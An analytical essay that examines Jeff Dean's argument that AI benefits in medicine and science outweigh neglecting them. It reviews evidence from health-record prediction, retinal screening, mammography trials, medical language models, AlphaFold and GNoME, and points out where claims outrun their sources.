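# Jeff Dean's case for AI: medicine, science and the weighing of benefits against risks

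## Who Jeff Dean is and what the argument says

Jeff Dean is a computer scientist who worked at Google from 1999 until August 2026. He ran its artificial intelligence (AI) research for about five of those years and oversaw its health division for about three. He now heads Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. In talks and writing, Dean has argued that the benefits of AI are clearest in medicine and science, that securing them takes deliberate effort, and that ignoring them is as serious a mistake as ignoring the risks. Many technology executives say something similar, but Dean had the staff and budget to act on the medical part of the argument, and his company now depends on the scientific part being right.

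### From epidemiology software to Discovery Loop

Dean was interested in health before Google existed. In high school and during college summers he wrote software for analysing epidemics, first at the US Centers for Disease Control and later at the World Health Organization, where he also worked on forecasts of the HIV pandemic in 1990 and 1991. His research page at Google, *Jeffrey Dean*, lists two undergraduate theses from 1990, one on training neural networks on many processors at once and one on the economic impact of HIV/AIDS. He joined Google in mid-1999, when it had about 25 employees, and became known there for systems that spread storage and computation across many machines. In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team.

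Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*, dates Dean's time as head of Google AI to 2018–2023. For part of that period, his job included medicine. In 2018 Google set up a division called Google Health to bring together projects that had developed separately across the company. (An older Google Health, a service for storing personal medical records, had closed in 2012.) Google hired David Feinberg, a physician who ran the Pennsylvania hospital system Geisinger, to lead the new division. According to Healthcare Dive, Feinberg was to report to Dean and work closely with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean announced the hire in a November 2018 tweet, reproduced in Pulse's *Google just hired a big name CEO in healthcare*, and wrote that four or five years of early work had shown how AI could help doctors detect cancer and eye disease. The division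 also absorbed the health team of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Kahn (2021), in *Google Health chief leaves to become CEO of health tech company Cerner*, recounts that this team had worked on reading eye scans and on an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury.

The division lasted three years. In June 2021 Google began moving more than 130 of its roughly 700 staff to other units, and on 19 August Dean told employees in a memo that Google Health would no longer operate as one organisation. Feinberg left to run Cerner, a maker of medical records software. Fierce Healthcare's *Google says health projects will continue* reports where the remaining 570 people went. The team building a tool for searching patient records now reported directly to Dean, the medical imaging group went to a vice president for search and AI, and the chief medical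 officer went to the legal department. *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech’s quixotic health ambitions persist* (Mukherjee, 2021) quotes Dean's public explanation that some teams would sit "closer to product areas to help with execution".

Analysts told MedTech Dive that the division had little concrete to show for its three years. That is weak evidence about the technology, since Google cut no jobs in the break-up and the research continued. The episode is more informative about institutions, because one of the richest companies in the world, with an executive in charge who believed in medical AI, tried a single directed effort in health and then went back to letting each product line pursue its own.

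In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Dean became chief scientist of both the merged lab and Google Research, and co-led the work on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. On 5 August 2026 he posted that the next day would be his last at Google (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). He left with three long-time colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the staff messages from Pichai and Demis Hassabis that announced the changes, Pichai described Google as a founding investor in the new company and its cloud partner.

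Most of the work Dean cites to support his case is other people's, and he is open about this. His own contributions to medicine are fairly modest. He co-wrote a study on making predictions from hospital records and two review articles on machine learning in health care. His colleagues built the system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, came from DeepMind when it was still separate from Google Brain. Discovery Loop's website lists AlphaFold among the advances that its four founders pioneered or led between them, but it was Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who shared a Nobel Prize for that work.

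### The Grand Challenges

Dean has made this case many times, usually basing it on the fourteen "grand challenges" for the century that the US National Academy of Engineering published in February 2008. They include affordable solar energy, fusion energy, clean water, better medicines, health informatics (the use of data in health care), reverse-engineering the brain, preventing nuclear terror, and tools for scientific discovery. A committee led by former defense secretary William Perry drew up the list, and Google co-founder Larry Page was a member. According to the academy's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008), the committee declined to rank the problems or endorse particular ways of solving them. Dean added the idea that machine learning is the key to solving all of them.

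He was already using the list around 2016, to judge by the abstract of *Deep Learning and the Grand Engineering Challenges*, a lecture in which he looked back on five years of Google Brain. He used it again at a data conference in March 2018, and then for a wider audience at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, in May 2019. VentureBeat reported from the 2019 talk that the list came from the Army's engineers. That is wrong. In the transcript Dean credits the National Academy of Engineering, and the Academy's own release settles the matter. (The same report has a robot pouring drinks as well as an eight-year-old. Dean had said a four-year-old, and specifically not an eight-year-old.)

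The 2019 talk is also the best source for what Dean thinks the technology does. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers give it an example, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over many examples until it does well on new ones. In the retinopathy system, the input is a photograph of the retina and the output is one of five grades of disease. The right answers were hard to establish. Dean told the audience that two ophthalmologists grading the same image agree 60% of the time, and that one ophthalmologist regrading it a few hours later gives the same grade 65% of the time. So the team collected six or seven opinions per image, and later had three retinal specialists agree on a single grade together. A network trained this way learns the judgement of the people who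 labelled its examples, which is why Dean put so much emphasis on who they were.

The retinopathy model is a specialised system trained only to grade retinas, and it can do nothing else. A general model such as Gemini is trained on a very broad range of text and other data, and people can use it for many different tasks by describing what they want. Dean's examples in 2018 and 2019 were mostly specialised systems, though later in the I/O talk he already looked forward to much larger models that would switch on only the parts relevant to each example. By August 2026 he was talking about a single model with doctoral-level knowledge of many fields. The shift matters when checking his case, because a good result for a specialised eye-screening system is not evidence about a general model that answers medical questions, or vice versa.

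In January 2023 Dean signed a more guarded version of the argument, Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, with Pichai, Hassabis and two other Google executives, James Manyika and Marian Croak. The five wrote that AI could help with some of society's most pressing problems, giving medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate forecasting as examples, and they linked to the Grand Challenges site. They also listed nine kinds of risk, among them unsafe deployment, misuse, bias, weakened cybersecurity, misinformation and harm to workers. The list does not include humans losing control of advanced systems. They wrote that Google's approach to responsibility should "help shape" but not "slow down innovation" that benefits people. This sums up Dean's general position, but the text is a joint corporate letter, and nobody outside can tell which sentences are his.

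Dean's slides for the US National AI Advisory Committee in February 2024, *AI and Science at Google*, begin with all fourteen challenges and then cover Google's work in protein structure, medical imaging, genomics, brain mapping, weather, materials and chip design. They report that Med-PaLM, Google's language model adapted to answer medical questions, scored 85% on US medical exam questions. Dean described it as only a first step towards clinical use. Harms come up near the end, on a slide that reproduces Google's seven AI principles.

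The list appears again in Discovery Loop's founding statement of August 2026, where the founders name six of the challenges, including better medicines and health informatics, as problems their systems should eventually take on. They write that their approach can solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. Dean was more careful in the announcement thread, which his investor Jordan Jacobs republished. That text, credited to Jacobs and Dean, says the approach "can help with important subproblems" in nearly all fourteen challenges. This claim is more defensible, because fusion power and clean water depend on construction, money and politics as well as on experiments, and faster experiments shorten only part of the job.

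### The argument in four premises

Dean argues mainly by example, so the following reconstruction is the present author's and not his.

1. AI can improve medical care and spread scarce medical expertise.
2. AI can speed up the research on which the solution of large problems depends.
3. These gains need directed effort and will not come from the market alone.
4. Ignoring the gains is as big a mistake as ignoring the risks.

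Therefore people should develop AI, and steer it as they do.

Someone could accept that the medical and scientific gains are real and still want to halt development because they think the risks are much larger. Premise 4 is a reply to that view, since it implies that a halt would have downsides too. Premise 3 is a reply to people who accept the gains and conclude that companies should just go ahead with development. Because premises 1 and 2 use the word "can", they commit Dean to very little. A single working system would make either of them true, but the conclusion depends on gains that are large and that reach people.

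Dean made the clearest early statement of the medical premise in March 2018, when he said that a model trained on medical records could "distill the wisdom of all the doctors" who had treated millions of earlier patients, and offer predictions and suggestions to a health professional (BigDATAwire, *Jeff Dean Thinks AI Can Solve Grand Challenges*, 2018). At I/O a year later, he said that India was short of more than 100,000 eye doctors for retinopathy screening, and that 45% of patients lost some vision before they were diagnosed. The claim that AI can spread scarce expertise is separate from the claim that it can improve care, and it demands less of the software. A system no better than an average specialist would be very useful in a district that has none, provided that someone there can take the retinal photographs and treat the patients it flags.

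At the same March 2018 event, Dean said of the fourteen challenges, "I actually think machine learning is going to help with all of these." His best worked example in research comes from chemistry. Chemists who want to know a molecule's properties can run a simulation that takes about an hour. Researchers trained a neural network on the simulator's results, and it then predicted these properties about 300,000 times faster and, according to Dean, with no detectable loss of accuracy. At that speed, a chemist could screen 100 million molecules over lunch and come back to a shortlist of a thousand. But the network inherits the simulator's errors, and someone still has to make and test the thousand molecules.

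Dean's own words give less support to the premise about the market. In August 2026 he told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). That remark is about freedom of action and does not by itself imply that markets will underprovide the benefits. Asked that same week what he could do outside Google that he could not do inside it, he talked about focus and about how much computing power a small team can now rent (刘, 2026, *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*). The 2023 letter gives the premise some support, since its signatories called getting AI right a "collective effort" that includes governments and regulators. So does *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, a December 2024 paper by Cuéllar, Dean, Hennessy and six others,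 which offers guidelines for directing AI towards public benefit. The fate of Google Health fits the premise too. But venture capital firms and Alphabet are funding Discovery Loop, so Dean evidently expects at least some of these gains to attract private money.

The comparison between the two mistakes is the boldest part of the argument. In the January 2023 letter, Dean and his co-signatories defined getting AI right as delivering widely accessible benefits while mitigating risks. By that definition, a company that avoided every harm but delivered nothing would have failed. They did not say that this failure would be as bad as the opposite one, so premise 4 goes further than their wording. In his first public talk after leaving Google, at Stanford on 7 August 2026, Dean called the "vast majority" of uses of AI models "incredibly positive for the world", giving health care and education as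 examples. (Fore's article implies the talk was on 18 August, but 刘 had reported it by the 9th.) Dean's claim may well be true, but a small share of uses could still cause most of the harm.

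## Medicine: what AI has delivered for patients and doctors

Dean's central idea about medicine, which he has repeated for years, is that every past healthcare decision should inform every future one. A doctor may see a few tens of thousands of patients in a career, while a model could be trained on millions of records, including what happened to the patients afterwards. Any doctor who needs that experience could then draw on it through the model.

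He set this out in a 2019 review article in the New England Journal of Medicine, written with Alvin Rajkomar, a physician then at Google, and Isaac Kohane, who leads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard, Google team up to tap the collective mind in medicine* (2019) described the aim as giving physicians the collective wisdom of billions of medical decisions. The article opens with a man whose melanoma is twice mistaken for something harmless, first by a doctor who examines it and then in the first reading of a biopsy, and asks what would change if a team of experts could instantly review every decision. Dean and his co-authors admitted that machine learning drove surprisingly little of health care at the time.

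Two years later, on a podcast hosted by the physicians Eric Topol and Abraham Verghese, Dean called the idea complicated but a "good north star". *The future of EHRs*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how he thought it could work. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. A model could learn in the same way from medical records, treated as long sequences of events, to predict the next event or to answer a question such as whether the patient will develop diabetes within a year.

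The idea appears again in the 2024 paper, where Cuéllar and colleagues add that "we are currently far from that world". By late 2025 Dean was describing it as a moonshot and "super hard", according to TeamDay's summary of an interview he gave at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. (The summary dates the interview to 2024, but Dean talks in it about a chip that Google unveiled in April 2025. Metacast's *Jeff Dean on TPUs, AI Research, and Funding* (2025), from that December, describes what seems to be the same interview as recent.)

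### What the idea requires

In that interview, Dean named privacy, fragmented regulation and inconsistent data formats as obstacles. Hospitals record the same blood test under different names and in different units, so a model trained at one hospital may misread another's records. The 2024 paper therefore recommends that policymakers insist on open standards for exchanging health data and let hospitals train models together on records stripped of identifying details.

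Because Dean doesn't expect hospitals to send their records to one place, he proposes federated learning, which trains one model on separate stores of data without merging them. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital adjusts the model's values using its own patients' records and returns only the adjusted values. The server averages them, giving a hospital with 90,000 patients nine times the weight of one with 10,000, and sends the average out for another round. The returned values can leak information about individual patients, so engineers often add noise or encrypt each hospital's contribution. Federated learning also doesn't settle whether patients agreed to have their records used this way.

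The 2024 paper turns the idea into three milestones. A "healthcare aide" would take paperwork off doctors and nurses. "Narrow medical AI" would do one important job, and its makers would count the patients who benefit. "Broad medical AI" would learn from images, laboratory results, genomes and records together, carry out many tasks and explain its recommendations. The authors want the aide to come first, partly because clinicians have to trust AI before they will use it for diagnosis.

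On the potential benefit of better diagnosis, Cuéllar and colleagues write that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of US deaths. They cite a National Academies report, which relies on autopsy research, chiefly a review of 53 autopsy series that Shojania and colleagues published in JAMA in 2003. In the median series, 9% of autopsies revealed an error that had probably affected the outcome. The data therefore cover only patients who had an autopsy, in several countries and over nearly four decades. Doctors tend to request autopsies when they are unsure what happened. Allowing for this, Shojania and colleagues estimated a rate of 4.1% to 6.7% for a US hospital at the time.

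So the paper's sentence claims more than its source supports. The true figure could still be that high. In 2023 Newman-Toker and colleagues multiplied the incidence of dangerous diseases by rates of misdiagnosis and harm, and estimated 371,000 US deaths a year, more than a tenth of all US deaths. Both methods involve a lot of extrapolation. Even when an error contributed to a death, software might not have caught it, and correcting it might not have saved the patient.

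### Learning from hospital records

Dean's most direct contribution as a researcher is a 2018 study in npj Digital Medicine, with Rajkomar as first author and Dean as last. The team converted the records of 216,221 hospital stays at two US academic medical centres to an open standard called FHIR, then trained neural networks on everything in them, including the doctors' free-text notes. The networks predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for a conventional early warning score. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For unplanned readmission within 30 days, the networks had an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.76.

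These are good results, but deep learning may deserve less of the credit than the headline comparison suggests. In the supplement, the team reported that logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, did nearly as well when given the full records. The study was also retrospective, so nobody acted on the predictions and no patient could have benefited from them.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), including Kohane, Dean's co-author in 2019, raised a more awkward problem for Dean's idea in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, such as what the hospital charged for on the first day, with no test results or vital signs. The models still scored 0.89 for deaths in hospital and 0.71 for readmission, close to published models that used full records. Charges reflect what doctors chose to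 do, so a model can predict well from signs that a doctor is already worried, which is of little use to that doctor.

Past treatment decisions can also mislead a model. In the best-known case, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model trained on pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients did do better, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatic patients at high risk. Records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. Randomised trials solve this problem, and careful statistical methods do so less reliably, but adding more records does not.

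Predictions from patient records can save lives if someone acts on them. The best evidence is a 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues, which the 2024 paper cites and in which Google had no part. It evaluated a programme at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, that calculated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating and had remote nurses review the alerts and phone the ward. (The patients were on ordinary wards, not in intensive care as the 2024 paper says.) Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one after another. Among patients whose risk crossed the alert threshold, mortality within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme running, after statistical adjustment. The study wasn't randomised, and the predictions came from logistic regression. I would guess the nurses mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

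### Whose records

The 2018 study led to a lawsuit. One of the two hospitals, the University of Chicago's, had removed patients' names but left in the dates of treatment and the free-text notes. In 2019 a former patient sued the university and Google, arguing that Google could identify people by matching the dates with the location data it holds. Nobody showed that Google had done so. A judge dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because the patient had shown no concrete injury.

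The larger dispute began in November 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was collecting the records of millions of patients in 21 states from the hospital chain Ascension. The records included names and dates of birth. Neither patients nor their doctors had been told, and at least 150 Google employees had access to much of the data. Federal health officials opened an inquiry.

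Google replied that this was an ordinary contract of the kind that US health privacy law allows between a hospital and its suppliers. Ascension was moving its systems to Google's cloud and testing a tool that let clinicians search a patient's whole record. Google said it could use the data only to provide those services and would not combine them with data from its consumer products. The reply answers the charge of illegality fairly well, but it doesn't address why patients should have to learn about the arrangement from a newspaper.

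Dean was in charge of Google's health work at the time, and his stated standard is stricter than the law Google relied on. Speaking about online services in American Scientist's *First Person*, he said people should control whether companies collect their data and be able to delete it. Ascension's patients had no such choice. Federated learning would meet part of the objection, because the records would stay in the hospital. But people who object to a company profiting from their records would still object, and a hospital that lets patients opt out would not have data on every past decision.

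### Retinal screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy avoids many of these difficulties, because the input is a photograph and specialists can check the answer. Dean managed the wider research effort and has promoted the results for years, but he did not co-write the main study, which Gulshan and colleagues published in JAMA in 2016. They trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs graded by 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees, then tested it on two separate sets of 9,963 and 1,748 images. At a setting chosen to limit false alarms, the network detected 90% of the cases that needed referral in the first set and 87% in the second, and correctly cleared about 98% of the rest.

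The system was harder to use in Thai clinics. Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, watched nurses use it at eleven clinics in 2018 and 2019. Of the first 1,838 images the nurses submitted, the system rejected 21% as too poor to grade, often because the clinic had no properly darkened room. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Tests on clean images don't reveal these problems, and to Google's credit, its own researchers published them.

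In a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the same images, with equally few false alarms. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that Google and its partners had provided over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, with results in as little as two minutes. The partners in India and Thailand aim to provide six million free screenings over a decade, according to Google's *Advancing healthcare and scientific discovery with AI*. India alone has about 100 million adults with diabetes, most of whom should have their eyes checked regularly, so even six million screenings would meet only a small part of the need.

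Screening can save a patient's sight only if the patient then reaches a specialist and gets treatment. Faster results seem to help patients reach a specialist. In a Rwandan trial of a different system, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) found that 52% of patients who got an immediate AI result went to their referral appointment, against 40% of those who waited for a human grader. Google has published screening counts and accuracy figures, but no count of people who kept their sight because of the system. I expect the number is well above zero, since treatment works and these clinics had few specialists.

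### Mammography

Breast screening has the strongest trial evidence of any medical use of AI that Dean cites. He is purely an advocate here, because the Swedish MASAI trial used Transpara, software from ScreenPoint Medical, and Google had no part in it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in the AI group sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

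The 2024 paper cites the trial's 2023 interim report, which covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The trial's later results are better.

| MASAI outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
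| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. The interval cancer results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, come closest to measuring a benefit to patients. Interval cancers appear between screening rounds, after a clear result, and tend to be more dangerous. Their rate was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was at least not worse, and the result met that standard.

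In the table, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or perhaps never. Finding a cancer two years sooner can make a great difference, and the position paper notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it interprets as a sign of real benefit. How many lives this saves is unknown. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found no trial with mortality results and notes that the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial in one country with one system. Still, cutting the reading work by almost half with no loss of accuracy is a solid gain where radiologists are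 scarce.

Google's mammography system is at an earlier stage. Hassidim and Chou report that, in studies with Imperial College London and the UK's National Health Service, it identified 25% of interval cancers that the original screening had missed. Researchers can identify an interval cancer only after it has surfaced, so this figure shows what the system could have caught, and no woman's cancer was found earlier in these studies.

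### From exam scores to clinics

Language models come closest to the 2024 paper's broad medical AI. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in December 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% five months later. Dean oversaw Google's research at the time but did not co-write either model's paper. Google reported 91.1% for a successor, Med-Gemini. In a Google presentation, Brisk (2025) described the exams as saturated, meaning they no longer separate one good model from another.

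Physicians' ratings of longer answers were more informative. Clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to be in line with scientific consensus, almost the same share as for other clinicians' answers. But they found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of the model's answers, compared with 1.4% of the clinicians'. With Med-PaLM 2, physicians preferred the model's answers to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria. The physicians were rating written answers to written questions, without seeing patients.

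Google's next system, AMIE, takes a patient's history by asking questions. In a study in Nature in 2025, actors playing patients held text conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, across 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, though the format favoured AMIE because doctors don't normally work by typing. Research with real patients followed in 2026. Hassidim and Chou describe tests at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where AMIE takes histories before appointments and flags urgent symptoms, and a nationwide study of AI-driven telehealth with the company Included Health.

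They also describe a Personal Health Agent, which combines the roles of data scientist, medical expert and health coach to advise people based on data from their wearable devices. In October, *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported on a Nature study of what is apparently the same agent. The agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. Outperforming a general chatbot is a low bar for a health adviser, and safety gaps in about one summary in six are too many for a product that people would use without a doctor. However, the 17% figure does not measure how many people were harmed.

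Doctors have so far gained more from AI that writes than from AI that diagnoses. In 2021 Dean said that his group had worked on turning a recording of a consultation into a draft note for the doctor to edit. The healthcare aide proposed in the 2024 paper would do the same. Such tools are now common. One of the first randomised trials, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared two of them among 238 doctors in 2024 and 2025. One cut the time spent on each note by about 10% relative to usual practice, and the other made no clear difference.

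### Doctors and AI together

A central claim of the 2024 paper is that people and AI can do more as a team than either can alone. The healthcare chapter makes a weaker claim, that collaboration "might help" because people and AI make different mistakes, and a footnote cites evidence on both sides.

The favourable study concerns skin cancer. Cuéllar and colleagues write that AI help raised correct cancer diagnoses from 81% to 86%. If their source is the 2024 meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, which fits the description, they have mixed up two results. In that study, the share of harmless lesions correctly identified rose from 81% to 86%, and the share of cancers caught rose from 75% to 81%. Either way, AI help improved diagnosis, most of all for less experienced clinicians. The unfavourable study is probably a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 doctors worked through written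 cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

Finale Doshi-Velez, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had already helped produce a similar warning. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some with a machine's treatment recommendation attached. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly outside medicine, and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better, because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

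MASAI doesn't settle the matter, because no group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone. It shows that one radiologist with AI can often replace two without it. Topol, the cardiologist who interviewed Dean in 2021, writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026) that reading medical images more accurately is AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far. Relying on AI also has a drawback. At four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies detected precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before AI was introduced.

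In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that further weakens the case for teams of doctors and AI. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Given this gap, a physician who overrules the system will usually be wrong, at least on cases like these. Real patients also have to be examined, persuaded and treated, and someone has to be accountable for the result. Those are good reasons to keep doctors in charge of care, but the 2024 paper gives a different one.

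## Science: from AlphaFold to automated experiments

AlphaFold, a success that hardly anyone disputes, supports Dean's premise that AI can speed up the research on which large problems depend. The science chapter of the 2024 paper opens with it, and Cuéllar and colleagues call protein folding the "poster child" for AI in science. DeepMind built AlphaFold without Dean, though Oriol Vinyals, one of his co-founders at Discovery Loop, is one of 34 co-authors on the 2021 Nature paper that describes the system.

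### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading its sequence is cheap, but finding its shape in a laboratory can take months or years and involves firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. Biologists had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for about half a century.

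AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. Given a protein's amino acid sequence, it searches for related sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses such patterns to work out the amino acids' relative positions, converts these into three-dimensional coordinates, and refines the result by processing it several more times. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score.

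The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out since 1971. John Jumper, who led the project with Demis Hassabis, told Cuéllar and colleagues that the archive helped make AlphaFold possible. They give its size as 200,000 structures, though it held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the 2020 version. Few fields have a comparable archive. Its managers assume that each structure costs roughly $100,000, so replacing them all would cost around $20 billion.

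Biologists also had a good test in a competition called CASP. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not yet published, and ask competitors to predict the structures from the sequence alone. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

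Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026), and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, more than two million scientists in 190 countries have used AlphaFold, and Michael Levitt, an earlier Nobel laureate, judged that it advanced the field by 10 to 20 years. DeepMind has published predictions for over 200 million proteins, a thousand times as many as the archive holds.

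Research on the nuclear pore shows AlphaFold's usefulness better than counts of its users do. The pore is a huge assembly of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. In 2022, Mosalaganti and colleagues combined AlphaFold's predictions with microscope data to model more than 90% of the human pore's scaffold. The laboratory data were still essential. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that about one in ten of even the most confident predictions had errors serious enough to rule out detailed uses such as drug design.

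### From structures to medicines

Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that binds to it. But a drug also has to reach the right tissue without poisoning the patient, and the protein it binds to has to play a role in the disease. Many drugs fail in mid-stage trials because they bind as intended but patients get no better, and a more accurate structure doesn't prevent those failures.

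AlphaFold has already shortened the early steps of drug discovery. Ren and colleagues (2023), working with the company Insilico Medicine, studied CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer whose structure no one had determined experimentally. They used AlphaFold's predicted structure to look for molecules that bind to the protein, and found one within 30 days after making seven compounds. The molecule was a starting point for chemists and far from ready for patients.

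Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn this kind of prediction into drugs, and in 2024 the company and DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. Hassabis first expected a clinical trial by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that when he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August, he told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic.

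Other companies' drugs have gone further, though AlphaFold did not produce them. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a randomised trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but the high-dose group had only 18 patients and the trial mainly tested safety. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose design relied heavily on physics simulation as well as machine learning, succeeded in two large late-stage trials that Takeda announced in December 2025.

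The best overall count is from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who followed molecules from companies that specialise in AI. Of the 24 that had completed phase one trials, which mostly test safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the ten that had completed phase two trials, which test whether a drug works, four succeeded, which is about normal. Ten is a very small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had made chemists better at designing molecules and hadn't yet made biologists better at choosing targets.

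### Crystals and contrails

The 2024 paper's other examples of scientific success are more mixed. It says Google DeepMind's GNoME "successfully discovered" 2.2 million new crystals, when it should have said "predicted". The 380,000 most stable are candidates for synthesis.

GNoME is a neural network that estimates the energy of a crystal. The researchers generated candidates, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the network to select the promising ones. They checked those with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. By the end, more than 80% of the selected structures passed the check, up from under 6% at the start. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds has lower energy. The 2.2 million crystals were stable when compared with earlier databases, and 380,000 remained stable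 when the team also compared them with each other. Other scientists had independently made 736 of them.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list in 2024 and found that many entries were simple variations on known compounds. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes practical use very unlikely. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", on the grounds that a material is something with a use. They still expected a list this long to contain some interesting compounds.

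Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper's claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. That reply answers a charge that the predictions are wrong, but it doesn't address Cheetham and Seshadri's main complaint, that a stable crystal can still be far from useful.

In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, which used GNoME's data to help choose its targets, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new compounds. They argued that the automated analysis had misinterpreted the results, and that in about two-thirds of the cases the robot had probably made a known compound in which atoms of different elements were mixed at random, instead of the predicted compound, in which they were ordered. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, defended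 it as a demonstration of what a laboratory could do without people, but accepted that a human could do a better analysis.

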